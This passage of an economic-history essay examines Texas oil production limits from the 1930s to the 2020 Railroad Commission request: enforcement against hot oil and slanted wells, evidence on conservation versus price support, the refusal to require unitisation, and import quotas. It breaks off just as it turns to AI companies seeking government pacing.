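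Tenders, combined with quotas that judges would uphold, best explain the decline in hot oil. An operator could get around an inspector at the well with a pipe or a bribe. To get around a tender, the operator needed a railway or pipeline company willing to break federal law, or a forged certificate that would fool one. Fines were small, but that mattered less once hot oil was hard to sell. The tenders worked much the same way in late 1934 as after March 1935, so the Connally Act probably contributed mainly a lasting legal basis for them.

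### The slanted wells of 1962

The federal government abolished its tenders in 1942. Its enforcement staff shrank from 92 people in 1948 to 23 in 1958, according to an official's testimony in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Connally Hot Oil Act Amendment* (1966). By then some East Texas operators were taking oil in a way that tenders would not have revealed.

Operators drilled slanted wells that started on one lease and ended beneath another. The oil lay about 3,500 feet down, so a well with an average slant of 8 degrees ended about 500 feet to one side. Small tracts required much less slant. The boundary of a square 1.1-acre tract is only about 110 feet from its center, so a well drilled there would cross it with a slant of less than 2 degrees.

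The operator could then stay within the well's quota and report every barrel. The figures from the tank, the pipeline and the refinery would all match because the reported quantity was correct, even though the reported location was false. Operators whose own land had run dry could keep using their quotas this way, and the quotas were worth having because the commission's formula had guaranteed even weak wells a minimum.

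Angled drilling also had lawful uses, such as reaching oil under houses or riverbeds, so the commission could not simply ban it. From 1948 it required operators to get permission before drilling at an angle. After drilling, an outside company had to survey the well and send the results directly to the commission. The Texas House of Representatives' *Official report to the House of Representatives of the 58th Legislature* describes a slanted well from 1950 whose papers all showed that it ended where it should.

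Commissioner Murray admitted to legislators that the agency had occasionally found deviated wells before April 1961, "but not from these reports" (The Texas Observer, 1962). He said that when a well was far off course, the survey report on it was false. The commission's staff had read the surveys as they came in, but could not tell from them whether the wells had been measured honestly.

Rumours finally prompted the commission to act. On 4 May 1962 it called East Texas operators to a hearing on its plan to have certain wells surveyed, and later that month it asked an outside body, the Texas Research League, to review its procedures, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas. State investigators then found many slanted wells, while 30 Texas Rangers stood by to protect the investigators from reprisals, TIME reported.

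The commission could tell honest surveys from false ones by measuring a well again. An oil company's witness told the Texas House of Representatives about a well that the company had drilled at an angle with the commission's permission. The commission's new readings at four depths were within one degree of those the company had filed.

The usual count is about 380 slanted wells, which is less than 2 percent of the number of wells in the field in 1937. Some may have gone undetected for many years. Chief Justice Calvert of the Texas Supreme Court wrote that one operator caught in the "dragnet" had drilled two wells in 1948, on tracts of 1.1 and 5.25 acres. Neighbours also sued, and Judge Bell noted in a federal appeal that some had won a judgment against an operator, H. L. Long, for oil that slanted wells on Long's lease had taken from theirs.

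Besides slanted wells, enforcement was vulnerable to collusion. James Wendover, the president of another oil company, told legislators in 1962 that lease operators were still arranging illegal production with the gaugers who measured oil for pipeline companies. If a gauger took part, the tank and pipeline figures could match and both be wrong.

Seizing hot oil had also become less useful. A federal court ruled in 1939 that hot oil remained contraband even after Texas confiscated and sold it, so the buyer could not ship it out of the state. By the 1960s there was almost no market for oil that had to stay in Texas, and some of the seized oil ended up on roads.

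Between fiscal years 1956 and 1965, federal prosecutors won only about seven hot oil cases a year, with fines totalling about $53,700 a year. Most operators may have obeyed the law, or investigators may have missed those who didn't. The slanted wells suggest that they missed at least some. Yet in January 1965, less than three years after the scandal, the Interior Department cut back its enforcement on the grounds that the states could now enforce their own rules.

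## Did the limits prevent waste or raise prices?

The stated aim of the Texas limits was mainly conservation, and the Railroad Commission defended its early orders on that basis. Safety was a smaller part of the case. East Texas operators burned unwanted gas in flares that lit up the towns, and in the summer of 1931 some threatened to dynamite other operators' wells or set the field on fire, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

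Officials did not present the limits as a way to fix prices. The Interstate Oil Compact, through which the oil states coordinated their policies from 1935, included an article denying any such purpose. But *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap, 1989) explains that the members had other reasons to write that article. They feared federal antitrust law, and Texas worried that explicit rules about demand would let the compact's commission regulate Texan oil. Texas law is also a poor guide to motives, because from November 1932 it counted any production beyond market demand as waste. The limits' effects on reservoirs and prices are better evidence, as are the alternatives that Texans rejected.

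### The evidence from the reservoirs

The case for conservation is strongest in East Texas. The field's pressure fell from about 1,625 pounds per square inch to an average of 1,228 by 11 August 1934, according to the engineering paper *Variations in Reservoir Pressure in the East Texas Field*. The average well stopped flowing by itself below about 800 pounds, so operators had used up nearly half the margin in under four years. The pressure fell faster when they produced faster, which fits the engineers' view that water was pushing in from the west and needed time to replace the oil. The judges in *MacMillan* had doubted that idea in 1931, but by 1934 engineers had the measurements to support it. The commission later set the field's total production limit according to pressure instead of demand.

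It is harder to say how much oil this saved. In the early 1960s a witness told Texas legislators that operators were recovering about 80 percent of the oil in East Texas, when the average field yielded less than 25 percent, according to the *Official report to the House of Representatives*. But East Texas had natural water pressure that many fields lack, so the limits can't explain the whole difference. Geologists' estimates of the field's eventual output also rose, from between one and two billion barrels in January 1933 to between four and six billion in October 1940, though some of that increase must have come from knowing the field better.

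The economist Erich Zimmermann compared 20 fields in four states, ten discovered before formal regulation and ten after it. Libecap and Wiggins report that fifteen years on, the older group was producing 8.6 percent of its peak output and the newer group 73.9 percent. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a field whose output is held down from the start has a low peak and plenty of oil left, so its later output will be a large share of that peak. The comparison is good evidence that the limits spread production over more years, but it doesn't show how much more oil the fields produced in total.

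Holding back output also reduced the need for storage above ground, where oil could leak, evaporate or catch fire. In 1928 the Hendrick field, where firms had produced freely, had tanks for nearly 11 million barrels. The neighbouring Yates field could produce more oil, but its operators had agreed to limit output and needed tanks for only 783,000 barrels. Hendrick had also lost so much pressure that its operators had to start pumping early, which added 10 cents to the cost of a barrel.

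The commission's orders against burning off gas are the clearest sign that it wanted to prevent waste for its own sake. Oil wells also produce gas, which many Texas operators burned because they could not sell it profitably. In 1947 the commission ordered operators in South Texas's Seeligson field to shut their oil wells until they put the gas to use, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the order.

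That order is hard to explain as price support. Crude had just jumped from about $1.20 a barrel to $2.60, according to the economist Alfred Kahn's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, later published as *The Combined Effects of Prorationing, the Depletion Allowance and Import Quotas* (1970). Demand was so strong that in 1948 the commission let wells produce their full quotas every day of the year. It had shut the Seeligson wells when oil was scarce, and their owners could reopen them by ending the waste.

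### The evidence from prices

The statewide limits followed a different pattern. Kahn lists the number of days a year on which Texas wells under control could produce their full quotas:

| Year | Days allowed | Share of the year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 366 | 100% | Strong post-war demand |
| 1949 | 278 | 76% | Mild recession |
| 1950 | 230 | 63% | Growing surplus capacity |
| 1952 | 261 | 71% | Korean War |
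| 1954 | 194 | 53% | Mild recession |
| 1958 | 122 | 33% | First full year after the Suez Canal reopened |
| 1962 | 97 | 27% | Lowest point |

The Texas commission cut allowed output by about a quarter between 1948 and 1949 because demand had weakened, not because the reservoirs had become more fragile. Over the following years the industry added wells faster than demand grew, so the commission had to keep cutting. In an open market, such a surplus would have lowered the price. Instead, buyers raised the price of crude in mid-1953 and again in January 1957, and the cutbacks largely kept it near that level.

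Prices had also moved with the limits in the 1930s. Soon after the September 1931 order, crude sold for several times its July price, and the price collapsed again in the spring of 1933, when the commission more than doubled the East Texas limit. Neither episode isolates the effect of the Texas limits, since Oklahoma had also shut its main fields in August 1931 and hot oil was plentiful in 1933. The 1933 increase is also hard to reconcile with the view that the limits served conservation, because the new limit was nearly twice the rate that engineers later thought the reservoir could sustain.

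The commission could support a price without setting it. Kahn explains that the leading buyer in each field, usually also its largest producer, posted a price. If other large buyers followed, the state limited output to what the market would take at that price.

A higher crude price could raise the after-tax profit of a company that also refined oil, even if it produced less crude than it refined. If crude rose by $1 a barrel and the price of gasoline didn't change, the company gained $1 on each barrel it produced and lost $1 on each barrel it refined. After the war, corporation tax took 52 percent of profits, but a tax break called the depletion allowance exempted 27.5 percent of the income from producing oil. The company kept about 62 cents of the extra dollar from production, while a dollar lost in refining cost it 48 cents after tax. It came out ahead if it produced more than 48/62, or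 77 percent, of the crude it refined. If the price of refined products rose by half as much as the price of crude, it needed to produce only about 40 percent.

Companies behaved roughly as this calculation predicts when crude prices rose in early 1969. The first five to raise their crude prices produced between 63 and 93 percent of the crude they refined. Four others, which raised gasoline prices but not crude prices, produced between about 40 and 58 percent. Nine companies are a small sample, but the two ranges don't overlap.

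Libecap's 1989 study covers 1933 to 1972. He treats the state limits and their federal support as a government-sponsored cartel, a group of producers that restricts output to keep the price up. His data include posted crude prices (in cash terms and adjusted for inflation), each state's output, and the Bureau of Mines' demand forecasts. He found that cash prices were higher and steadier under this system than companies had managed to keep them on their own, and that they had varied more between 1913 and 1933.

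Prices might have been steadier after 1933 because there were fewer large oil discoveries. Libecap checked this against the country's known reserves, which rose by over 36 percent between 1938 and 1939 and by nearly 32 percent between 1969 and 1970. He credits the oil states with containing the first surplus by jointly pressuring member states, and found that the second had no significant effect on prices. The second case is weak evidence because most of the new oil was in northern Alaska, and no pipeline carried it to market until 1977.

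Libecap also asked which states made the cuts. Many writers described Texas as the "swing producer", which adjusted its output to changes in demand so that other states didn't have to. To test this, he compared each state's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its output divided by the average. If Texas had made most of the adjustments, its figure should have been much higher than the others. He also tested for cointegration, a stable relationship between figures that drift over time. He concluded that the states had shared the cuts, because no Texas politician could easily ask the state's producers to bear them alone.

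This study makes a strong case that the limits supported prices, but it can't show how many cents they added to the price of a barrel, because the Second World War, federal price controls and general inflation also affected prices over those forty years.

### What the limits cost, and who paid

Kahn's main complaint was that the limits raised the cost of producing oil until it matched the price. Suppose a well costs $10,000 a year, mostly to repay the money spent on drilling, and can produce 10,000 barrels a year. At full output each barrel costs $1. If the state allows only 122 days of production a year, the well produces about 3,340 barrels, which cost about $3 each. With oil at $2.85, new wells like it stop being worth drilling once the state allows fewer than about 128 days. Until then people keep drilling, and the state has to cut the other wells' output further with each new well.

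An industry that cited its high costs to justify a higher price was therefore using a circular argument. Kahn also blamed tax breaks for much of the excess drilling, so the limits were not its only cause.

Some of the cost came from needless wells. Engineers told a congressional committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the East Texas field, and in 1939 the committee reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary ones. At $26,000 each, those wells would have cost about $600 million. Libecap and Wiggins report that the American Petroleum Institute's estimate, as of 1937, was only a little over $200 million, so the total depends heavily on how many wells one thinks the field needed.

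The rules also produced stranger forms of waste. By December 1932 the quota for an ordinary East Texas well had fallen to 37 barrels a day, while Texas law guaranteed 40 to a well that needed a pump. Owners responded by installing pumps, at $3,500 apiece, on wells that flowed without them.

The other large cost came from holding back cheap wells while expensive ones kept producing. Kahn thought that young, free-flowing wells could have supplied most of the country's oil at $2 a barrel or less. But regulators cut those wells' output the most and exempted hundreds of thousands of weak wells. Among controlled wells, the deepest and most expensive got the largest quotas. Under the 1965 Texas schedule, a well less than 2,000 feet deep could have a basic allowable of 74 barrels a day, while one at 14,000 feet could have 400.

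Defenders of the exemption for weak wells said that once an owner abandoned such a well, its oil was lost for good. Kahn replied that a weak well is not always expensive to run, since some 20,000 wells in Pennsylvania kept operating on an average of less than half a barrel a day. He added that if saving the oil in weak wells justified a price of $3, it would justify $4 or $10 even better, so someone had to ask whether the oil was worth the cost of saving it. The defenders' argument has some merit for old wells near the end of their lives, but it doesn't apply to the deep wells, because untouched oil at 14,000 feet would still have been there later.

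M. A. Adelman, an economist who favoured unitisation, estimated in 1964 that prorationing raised the cost of producing American oil by $4 billion a year. The country produced about 2.8 billion barrels that year, so this comes to about $1.40 a barrel, or roughly half the price. Kahn's testimony five years later supports the view that prorationing raised costs but gives no annual total. Libecap and Wiggins accept that the waste was extraordinary if Adelman was right, but they explain it as necessary to get small firms to accept any limits.

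Industry sources in the late 1940s claimed that the rules in Texas and three other states prevented 100,000 unnecessary wells a year, worth $10 billion. The number of wells is hard to believe, since on Kahn's figures the entire country drilled only about 57,000 in 1956, after a decade of rapid growth. The industry was also comparing the limits with an uncontrolled race, in which owners would have drilled even more, while critics such as Adelman compared them with unitised fields, where a single operator would have drilled far fewer wells. The limits could well have been better than the race but much worse than unitisation.

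The owners of small and weak wells benefited most clearly. They received the higher price without having to limit their output, as the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. Landowners gained from larger royalties and from the bonuses that companies paid for leases. Large companies that produced most of their own crude gained from the higher price but lost sales from their best wells. Independent refiners were usually worse off because they had to buy most of their crude.

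Consumers paid for most of this through the price of fuel. Much of their money did not become profit, because anyone could enter the business and people kept drilling until returns fell to ordinary levels. Oil companies often pointed out that their after-tax profits were no higher than those of other industries. Kahn agreed, and took this as proof that the extra money had gone into unnecessary wells.

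### Why Texas never required unitisation

Unitisation removes the reason to race regardless of demand, so it offers a test of what Texans wanted from the limits. A state interested only in preventing waste could have required unitisation where engineers recommended it and let the operators decide how much to produce. An Oklahoma field suggests how much unitisation could help. After the West Cement Medrano field became a unit, the operator shut the wells that wasted the most gas and put gas back into the rock. By 1951 this had raised output by 70,000 barrels a day above what it would otherwise have been, according to Libecap and Wiggins.

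Texas refused to compel its owners to unitise. By 1985 every other oil-producing state had passed a unitisation statute, according to Weaver (1986). A bill before the Texas Legislature (1999) would have let the Railroad Commission impose a unit if 80 percent of the operators and 80 percent of the royalty owners who responded agreed. The bill covered only the later stages of production, when operators inject water or other substances to push out more oil, and it still did not become law. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission's *IOGCC Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References* still lists Texas as the only major producing state without a compulsory unitisation law.

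The major companies generally favoured compulsory units, and small producers fought them, mainly through the Texas Independent Producers and Royalty Owners Association. In 1947 the small producers helped defeat a bill that would merely have allowed voluntary units. The legislature passed a voluntary law two years later, after strengthening the protection for owners who refused to sign. Over the next 26 years, supporters of compulsory units repeatedly tried and failed to get a law passed.

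Small owners had good reason to fear that joining a unit would reduce their income. Per-well quotas gave some of them access to their neighbours' oil, and a unit that shared its proceeds by acreage would have ended that advantage. Others had an unusually good lease and risked being outvoted by neighbours who undervalued it. A large company that lost on one lease could expect to gain on another, but many small owners had nothing else in the field.

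They also feared losing control, since somebody else would decide when to drill and how much to produce. Large firms had the same fear. MacDonald, in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, recalls that neither Atlantic Richfield nor British Petroleum would let the other run the huge Prudhoe Bay field in Alaska, so each operated part of it, which was somewhat less efficient.

MacDonald suggests that Texas may have needed compulsion less than Oklahoma did. Texas landowners often held large ranches, while settlers had taken up much of Oklahoma in 160-acre plots. In random samples of about 300 fields from each state, 65 percent of the Texas fields had a single operator, compared with only 18 percent of the Oklahoma fields. Fields with a single operator have no common-pool problem, but most of them were small. Among the largest Texas fields, which mattered much more to the state's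 output, fewer than 8 percent had a single operator.

The Texas limits were not a reliable substitute for unitisation. On the Kelly-Snyder field, pressure fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1952, while the state's quota system was in force. Voluntary unitisation agreements often covered only parts of a field. The Slaughter field in West Texas was split into 28 separate units or operating areas, whose owners drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to inject water and stop oil from crossing. These wells cost about $156 million and would have been unnecessary if one operator had run the field.

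Market-demand quotas even gave producers a reason to resent the unitisation of other fields. A newly unitised field could produce more, but the state total was fixed, so raising that field's quota meant cutting others. Producers who stood to lose complained loudly, and the state agencies tended to limit the increase. Officials concerned only with waste would have had no reason to hold back a field that had just become more efficient.

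The refusal to require unitisation is therefore strong evidence that conservation was not the only aim. It is weaker evidence of a plan to raise prices, because the majors, who gained from higher prices, also wanted unitisation. It points more directly to a third aim, keeping small producers in business. Texas could refuse compulsion without giving up on efficient recovery. Weaver found that the state achieved substantial unitisation without a statute requiring it, and MacDonald found that 46 percent of its largest fields were unitised by 1999, compared with 91 percent in Oklahoma.

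### How to tell protection from price support

A single limit could both prevent waste and raise prices, but only up to a point. Each field had a maximum rate at which it could produce without lasting damage, and a share of what buyers would take at about the current price. The lower of the two determined its output. In East Texas in 1937, the maximum safe rate was apparently lower, so the limit saved oil, and any support it gave the price was a side effect.

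In 1962 the limit based on market demand was much stricter across most of the state. Wells could use only 27 percent of the full quotas that the commission allowed in 1972. If the full quotas would have been equally safe in 1962, the commission kept the other 73 percent in the ground to support the price.

Four signs help to distinguish the two aims, and an outsider can check them without knowing what anyone privately intended:

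| Sign | Points to protection | Points to price support | What happened in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a cut | A measured hazard, such as falling pressure | Weak demand or a growing surplus | Pressure in East Texas by 1937 and burning gas in 1947, but demand for most statewide cuts |
| Who is exempt | Producers who cause little harm | Producers with votes or high costs, whatever harm they cause | Weak wells, some of which held oil that owners might otherwise have abandoned, and small tracts that drained their neighbours |
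| Whether lawmakers refused a rule that restricts output less | They adopt it if it removes the hazard | They refuse it although it would work | The legislature never required unitisation |
| Whether cuts end when the hazard does | They end once the hazard is gone | They last until demand recovers | Seeligson's wells could reopen once the gas was put to use, while statewide cuts lasted until demand caught up in 1972 |

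The signs are not equally reliable. An exemption for weak wells may save oil as well as win votes, and lawmakers may refuse a better rule because it would be unfair to some owners. The timing of a cut is stronger evidence because anyone can compare its start and end dates with records of pressure and demand.

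## How did outside supply affect the limits, and why did they end?

A limit that holds up the price of oil rewards every producer it doesn't cover. Outsiders get the higher price without giving up any sales, so they have good reason to produce more. (Limits on American AI companies might benefit foreign developers in a similar way.)

Take a market where buyers want 1,000 barrels a day at $3 each, with Texas supplying 400 and everyone else 600. If the others raise their output to 650, Texas must cut its own to 350 to keep the price at $3. The others then take in an extra $150 a day, and Texas loses the same amount. Each further cut hurts more, because

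percentage cut in Texas output = percentage cut in total supply ÷ Texas's share of the market

To cut total supply by 5 percent, Texas has to cut its own output by 12.5 percent if it has 40 percent of the market, and by 25 percent if it has 20 percent.

Texas was large enough to carry this burden for decades. Childs (1990) writes in *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* that the Railroad Commission controlled 35 to 45 percent of American oil and gas between 1930 and the 1970s. Texas could try to persuade other states to limit their output too, but it needed the federal government to limit oil imports.

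### The Interstate Oil Compact

Representatives of the oil states signed the Interstate Oil Compact in Dallas on 16 February 1935, and Congress consented to it that August. By then Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas, New Mexico, Illinois and Colorado had ratified it. California's representatives signed it, but the state had not ratified it.

The interstate oil compact (U.S. Congress, 1935) committed each member to pass or keep laws against several kinds of physical waste, such as letting water flood an oil-bearing layer or letting gas escape. Members also promised to keep hot oil out of commerce and to punish waste severely. None of these promises capped output, so a state could keep them all and still produce as much as its reservoirs could safely yield. Illinois was a member, yet *America's 1926 Oil Glut* (Bradley, 2015), a post on a free-market blog, names Illinois and California as the important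 oil states that did not follow Oklahoma and Texas in imposing mandatory limits.

The Compact set up a commission with one representative from each state, but the commission could only make recommendations. Even a recommendation needed both a majority of the states at the meeting and a majority weighted by how much oil each state produced. Texas produced more than the other five members together, so it could block any proposal but could not pass one alone. A state that broke its promises did not have to compensate the others, and any state could leave on sixty days' notice.

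Although the Compact was only a loose agreement among states, it gave Texas one way to discourage federal control. In *Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939*, Allred urged Texas legislators to ratify it quickly because Congress was considering its own oil bills and the states' actions would influence them.

The Compact lasted, but it never gained the power to set quotas. *Extension of the Interstate Compact to Conserve Oil and Gas* (Cannon, 1976), a White House memo, recommended that President Ford sign a renewal. By then 29 producing states belonged, and the Interior Department described the commission as an advisory body. Congress's consent had expired more than two years earlier, and the commission had kept operating without it.

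### Did Texas carry the other states?

In practice, the states coordinated their output by following the Bureau of Mines' estimates of demand. Texan officials complained that their neighbours held back less. When the commission set eight producing days for April 1958, Commissioner Olin Culberson said nearby states "are not playing ball" because they had made proportionally smaller cuts (Texas Observer, 1958).

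Figures from the early 1960s support him. In the first quarter of 1962, Texas produced 2.9 percent less oil than a year earlier, while national output rose by 0.7 percent and South Louisiana's by 17 percent. In the first two months of 1963, Texas output fell by another 4.2 percent and Louisiana's rose by 4.9 percent. The Texas Business Review (1962) expected national output to grow by about 2 percent in 1963 but saw little prospect of more producing days for Texas. It explained that other states "do not prorate as closely to market demand as Texas does", so they could easily supply the increase.

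In *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, Libecap found that the states shared the cuts, which seems to conflict with these figures. But he mainly compared how much each state's output varied, and a state can lose market share without its output varying much. Texas produced about as much oil in October 1962 as in the same month of 1960 and 1961. It was giving up growth to other states, even if they all shared the sharper cuts. The 1957 glut affected other states too. Time reported that October that Louisiana's wells were producing at their lowest rate ever, and that Oklahoma was suing Gulf Oil for $500 million for buying less of its crude.

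Texan politics also limited how much output the state could give up. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001) concludes that Texas could adjust its total output to keep the price on target only within a limited range.

### California's voluntary limits

Oil producers in California agreed to limit output without a compulsory quota. *Unit Operation of Oil Pool* (Allen, 1931) describes how operators at the Santa Fe Springs field agreed to cut their output from more than 270,000 barrels a day to 150,000. A few days later, operators at Long Beach agreed to a limit of 110,000. Each group chose an umpire to run its programme, and the two umpires soon oversaw cuts in almost every field in the state.

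These agreements could work for a while. In March 1930, newspapers reported that statewide output was within 3.2 percent of a quota of 609,000 barrels a day, but by May they reported that the plan was in danger. Schurman and Sabin (2003), in *Public Policy, Oil Production, and Energy Consumption in Twentieth-Century California*, conclude that voluntary cuts, a law against wasting gas, and attempts to run each field as a single unit had all failed to curb production by early 1931.

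To make cooperation profitable, some independents formed the Oil Producers Sales Agency, which found buyers and negotiated prices for members who kept to their quotas. By one estimate, it represented 40 percent of the state's industry by August 1931. It had less influence over bankrupt companies, because the court-appointed receivers running them were supposed to protect creditors and did not have to join the cuts.

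The major companies wanted the state to enforce the quotas but did not want a strong regulator like the Railroad Commission, so they backed a bill by State Senator Will Sharkey for a commission on which oil companies would elect five of the six members. The governor signed it in June 1931. Many independents opposed the law, and its opponents forced a referendum. On 3 May 1932, Californians rejected it by 1,124,592 votes to 303,417, according to *Oil Control* (1932), a record of the ballot.

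The vote doesn't show why people voted as they did, but the law had an obvious weakness. At a 1931 legislative hearing, a state senator had suggested that if California protected oil companies from overproduction, it should also protect drivers from overcharging. Felix Smith of Standard Oil of California answered that competition would keep gasoline prices fair, even though his company wanted the state to restrict the supply of crude. In 1939, 61 percent of voters rejected another oil control law.

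The companies therefore kept their voluntary system, which left the umpire dependent on them. In 1936 the umpire gave production statistics to state tax officials without the companies' permission. Executives were furious, since the figures might lead to higher taxes, and several proposed abolishing the office, which one of them called "a creation of the oil industry".

The voluntary quotas also failed to balance supply with demand. Jensen (1940), in *Recent Changes In California Voluntary Oil-Curtailment Methods*, reports that 40.9 million barrels went into storage between August 1937 and April 1939, or about 67,000 barrels a day more than buyers took. Stocks then fell by 5.5 million barrels over the next four months. Between August 1937 and August 1939, the number of wells rose by 7 percent and their estimated potential by 74 percent, from 1.3 million to 2.3 million barrels a day. But the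 critic William Kemnitzer called California's potential "largely fictitious" in 1938 and said that supporters of quotas used it to exaggerate the danger of ending them.

California probably weakened the Texas limits less than its size suggests. Childs notes that California's fields were not economically tied to those of Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and Louisiana.

### Keeping foreign oil out

Small producers demanded protection from imports well before Texas had a firm legal basis for its limits. In January 1931 delegates from the oil states met in Washington and asked for a partial embargo on foreign crude and a complete ban on refined products. Interior Secretary Ray Lyman Wilbur refused. He thought that if the government kept out foreign oil, the large companies would open the American wells they had shut, and the glut would continue.

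Congress compromised in 1932 with a tax of half a cent a gallon on imported crude, or 21 cents a barrel. That was a serious obstacle when American crude sold for less than a dollar, but it would have mattered much less at the post-war price of nearly $3.

After the war, imports and unused American capacity both grew. The table combines figures from *1955 Petroleum Imports* (1955), a review of the national oil supply, with Kahn's count of Texas producing days.

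| Period | Imports as a share of new US supply | Spare US capacity, barrels a day | Texas producing days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–48 | 6.9 to 8.0% | Little | 366 in 1948 |
| 1950 | 12.6% | Between 781,000 and 1,083,000 | 230 |
| 1954 | 13.0% | More than 2 million | 194 |

Texas producers blamed foreign oil for the days they were not allowed to pump, and the figures up to 1950 fit that complaint. But between 1950 and 1954 the import share barely rose, while spare capacity roughly doubled. Most of the added spare capacity must have come from new American wells.

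In 1957 the federal government asked importers to limit their imports voluntarily. That July, Texas cut its allowable to 13 days of production a month, which Time called the biggest cut in the state's history, and four associations of independents sent telegrams to Washington blaming imports. The following spring, President Eisenhower lowered the voluntary limit for the area east of the Rocky Mountains by 58,400 barrels a day, to 713,000. Texas had cut its own output by almost nine times as much in March alone. Governor Price Daniel of Texas called the import cut "completely unenforceable". The president's main sanction was telling government agencies not to buy from companies that ignored the limit.

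Not everyone in Texas wanted foreign oil kept out. R. R. Dawson, who led a union of 4,000 oil workers, told the Railroad Commission that its purpose was "to prevent waste, not to control prices". He suggested letting the price fall a little so that Texas could compete with foreign crude and produce more. Import limits were the alternative to a lower price, because the higher Texas kept its price, the more attractive imports became.

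The federal civil defence office also judged the voluntary limits too weak. Time's *OIL* reports that it recommended a mandatory limit of 1,025,000 barrels a day on crude and products, compared with 1,113,600 under the voluntary programme. On 10 March 1959 Eisenhower made the limits mandatory, citing national security. Under his proclamation, published by The American Presidency Project, the interior secretary was to allocate imports and issue licences for them.

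Refineries that could not use foreign oil sold their import rights, known as tickets, to those that could. Arnold, the former supply planner, recalls that a ticket was worth the price difference between American and Middle Eastern crude. He credits the import limits with making the state quotas work.

The import limits soon had loopholes too. A later proclamation exempted Canadian and Mexican crude, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Officials interpreted the exemption for oil arriving overland so generously that Mexican oil could qualify even if it came by tanker to Brownsville, Texas. Knowledge Problem's *Politicized Implementation of U.S. Oil Import Quotas, 1959-1973* describes how workers there loaded the oil onto trucks, which carried it into Mexico and then back across the border.

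Mandatory quotas did not restore Texas's lost producing days. The state allowed 123 days of production in 1959 and only 97 in 1962. It might have had to cut further without the quotas, but they did not limit new American wells or growing output in other states.

The large importers dismissed the national security argument. Time's *“National Security” v. Free Trade* reported their argument that if the country needed oil for emergencies, it should import more and save its own. But oil in the ground is little help in a sudden crisis unless someone has already drilled the wells, and Texas had thousands of wells that could produce more.

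Those wells were useful in June 1967, when Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States, Britain and West Germany during a war with Israel. The Railroad Commission of Texas called in company executives and raised the state's allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day. *1969 US Petroleum Imports* (1969) credits America's spare capacity and self-sufficiency in crude with overcoming the embargo, and adds that the country could also export oil. This was a benefit of holding wells back, although consumers had paid for it through years of higher prices.

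### The end in 1972

Texas cut its output again after the 1967 crisis. By February 1969 output was 22 percent below its August 1967 peak, and wells could produce only 42.8 percent of their full quotas. Demand then began to catch up, and the commission allowed 45.6 percent in March and 49.9 percent in April.

American oil production declined after peaking in 1970, while demand continued to grow. The limits may have contributed to the decline because, according to Kahn's figures, Texas allowed too few producing days from 1958 to 1962 for a typical new well to be profitable. By March 1972 buyers wanted all the oil that most Texas wells could safely produce, so the commission raised the allowable to 100 percent from 1 April.

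Some accounts, including the Austin Monitor's, date the last use of the limits to 1973, while *Impressions from the TRRC’s Historic Decision Against Prorationing* (Sigler and Shelton, 2020) gives 1972. The commission's records support 1972, since the commission described its small cut of November 1976 as the first below 100 percent in nearly five years. The 1973 date may come from confusion with the federal import quotas, which ended in 1973.

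Texas could no longer relieve a shortage by letting its wells produce more. In October 1973, Arab producers cut output and imposed another embargo during a second war with Israel, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five exporting countries had founded in 1960, now had the spare production capacity and therefore much of the power over prices.

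OPEC also faced the problem of outside supply. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* concludes that OPEC found coordination harder than the American states had, although it still strongly influenced world prices. Its members also had no government above them that could stop one country's excess oil at the border, the way the federal government had for Texas under the Connally Act.

### The 2020 request

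In early 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic cut demand for oil just as foreign producers were flooding the market. On 30 March two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the Railroad Commission to consider restoring limits. The commission held its first hearing on 14 April.

In 1931, major companies had wanted limits and many small East Texas operators had fought them. Now many smaller independents supported limits and the large integrated companies generally opposed them. The large companies had storage, pipeline space and enough money to survive a slump. Owen Anderson, an oil law professor, suggested to the Austin Monitor that they probably saw a chance to buy struggling rivals cheaply.

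Supporters argued that limits would spread the cuts fairly and save companies that had nowhere to send their oil from ruin. Scott Sheffield, Pioneer's chief executive, said he had never seen a free market in oil and preferred stable prices under quotas to booms and busts. Environmental groups joined some companies in proposing to cut production first at the wells that burned off the most gas, which would have tied the limits to physical waste.

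Opponents replied that the state should not choose winners and losers, and that Texas would lose sales to producers elsewhere. Green (2020), in *The Perils of a Proposal to Prorate Texas Production*, made this case for the American Petroleum Institute, whose directors had approved a national plan to limit output in 1929. He pointed to Alberta, which ordered cuts in December 2018. The price of its crude rose at first, but a little over a year later it was lower relative to other crudes than before the cuts. Many other things could have affected that price. The commission's chairman, Wayne Christian, also warned that no one on its staff had experience with quotas and that its computer systems could barely handle them.

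Even supporters accepted that cuts in Texas alone would not move the price. They hoped Texas would join a wider effort, since OPEC and other countries had just agreed to cut about 10 million barrels a day. President Trump had promised that American output would fall too, but he had no power to order it.

The commission dismissed the request on 5 May. According to Phenomenal World (2020), the commissioners had argued that low prices would reduce output without an order. But there was reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. Oil & Gas Journal's *A Texas-based oil cartel?* had pointed out that after oil prices halved in 2014 and 2015, American shale output took about eight months to decline even slightly.

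This time output fell much faster. One American oil price briefly dropped below zero in April, and national crude production fell from about 12.8 million barrels a day in March to about 10 million in May. The commissioners were right that producers would cut without an order, but that didn't address the independents' complaint about who would bear the losses. Phenomenal World warned in September that output could return quickly and cause another crash, but American production did not pass its earlier peak until 2023.

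## Why do AI companies want government to set the pace, and whom would it serve?

The oil producers who asked for limits in 2020 could go to a regulator that already had the power to impose them. AI companies had no such regulator in 2026. In July, their staff asked government for help in working out how to slow down, and by November the head of one company was asking for a law.

### The requests of 2026

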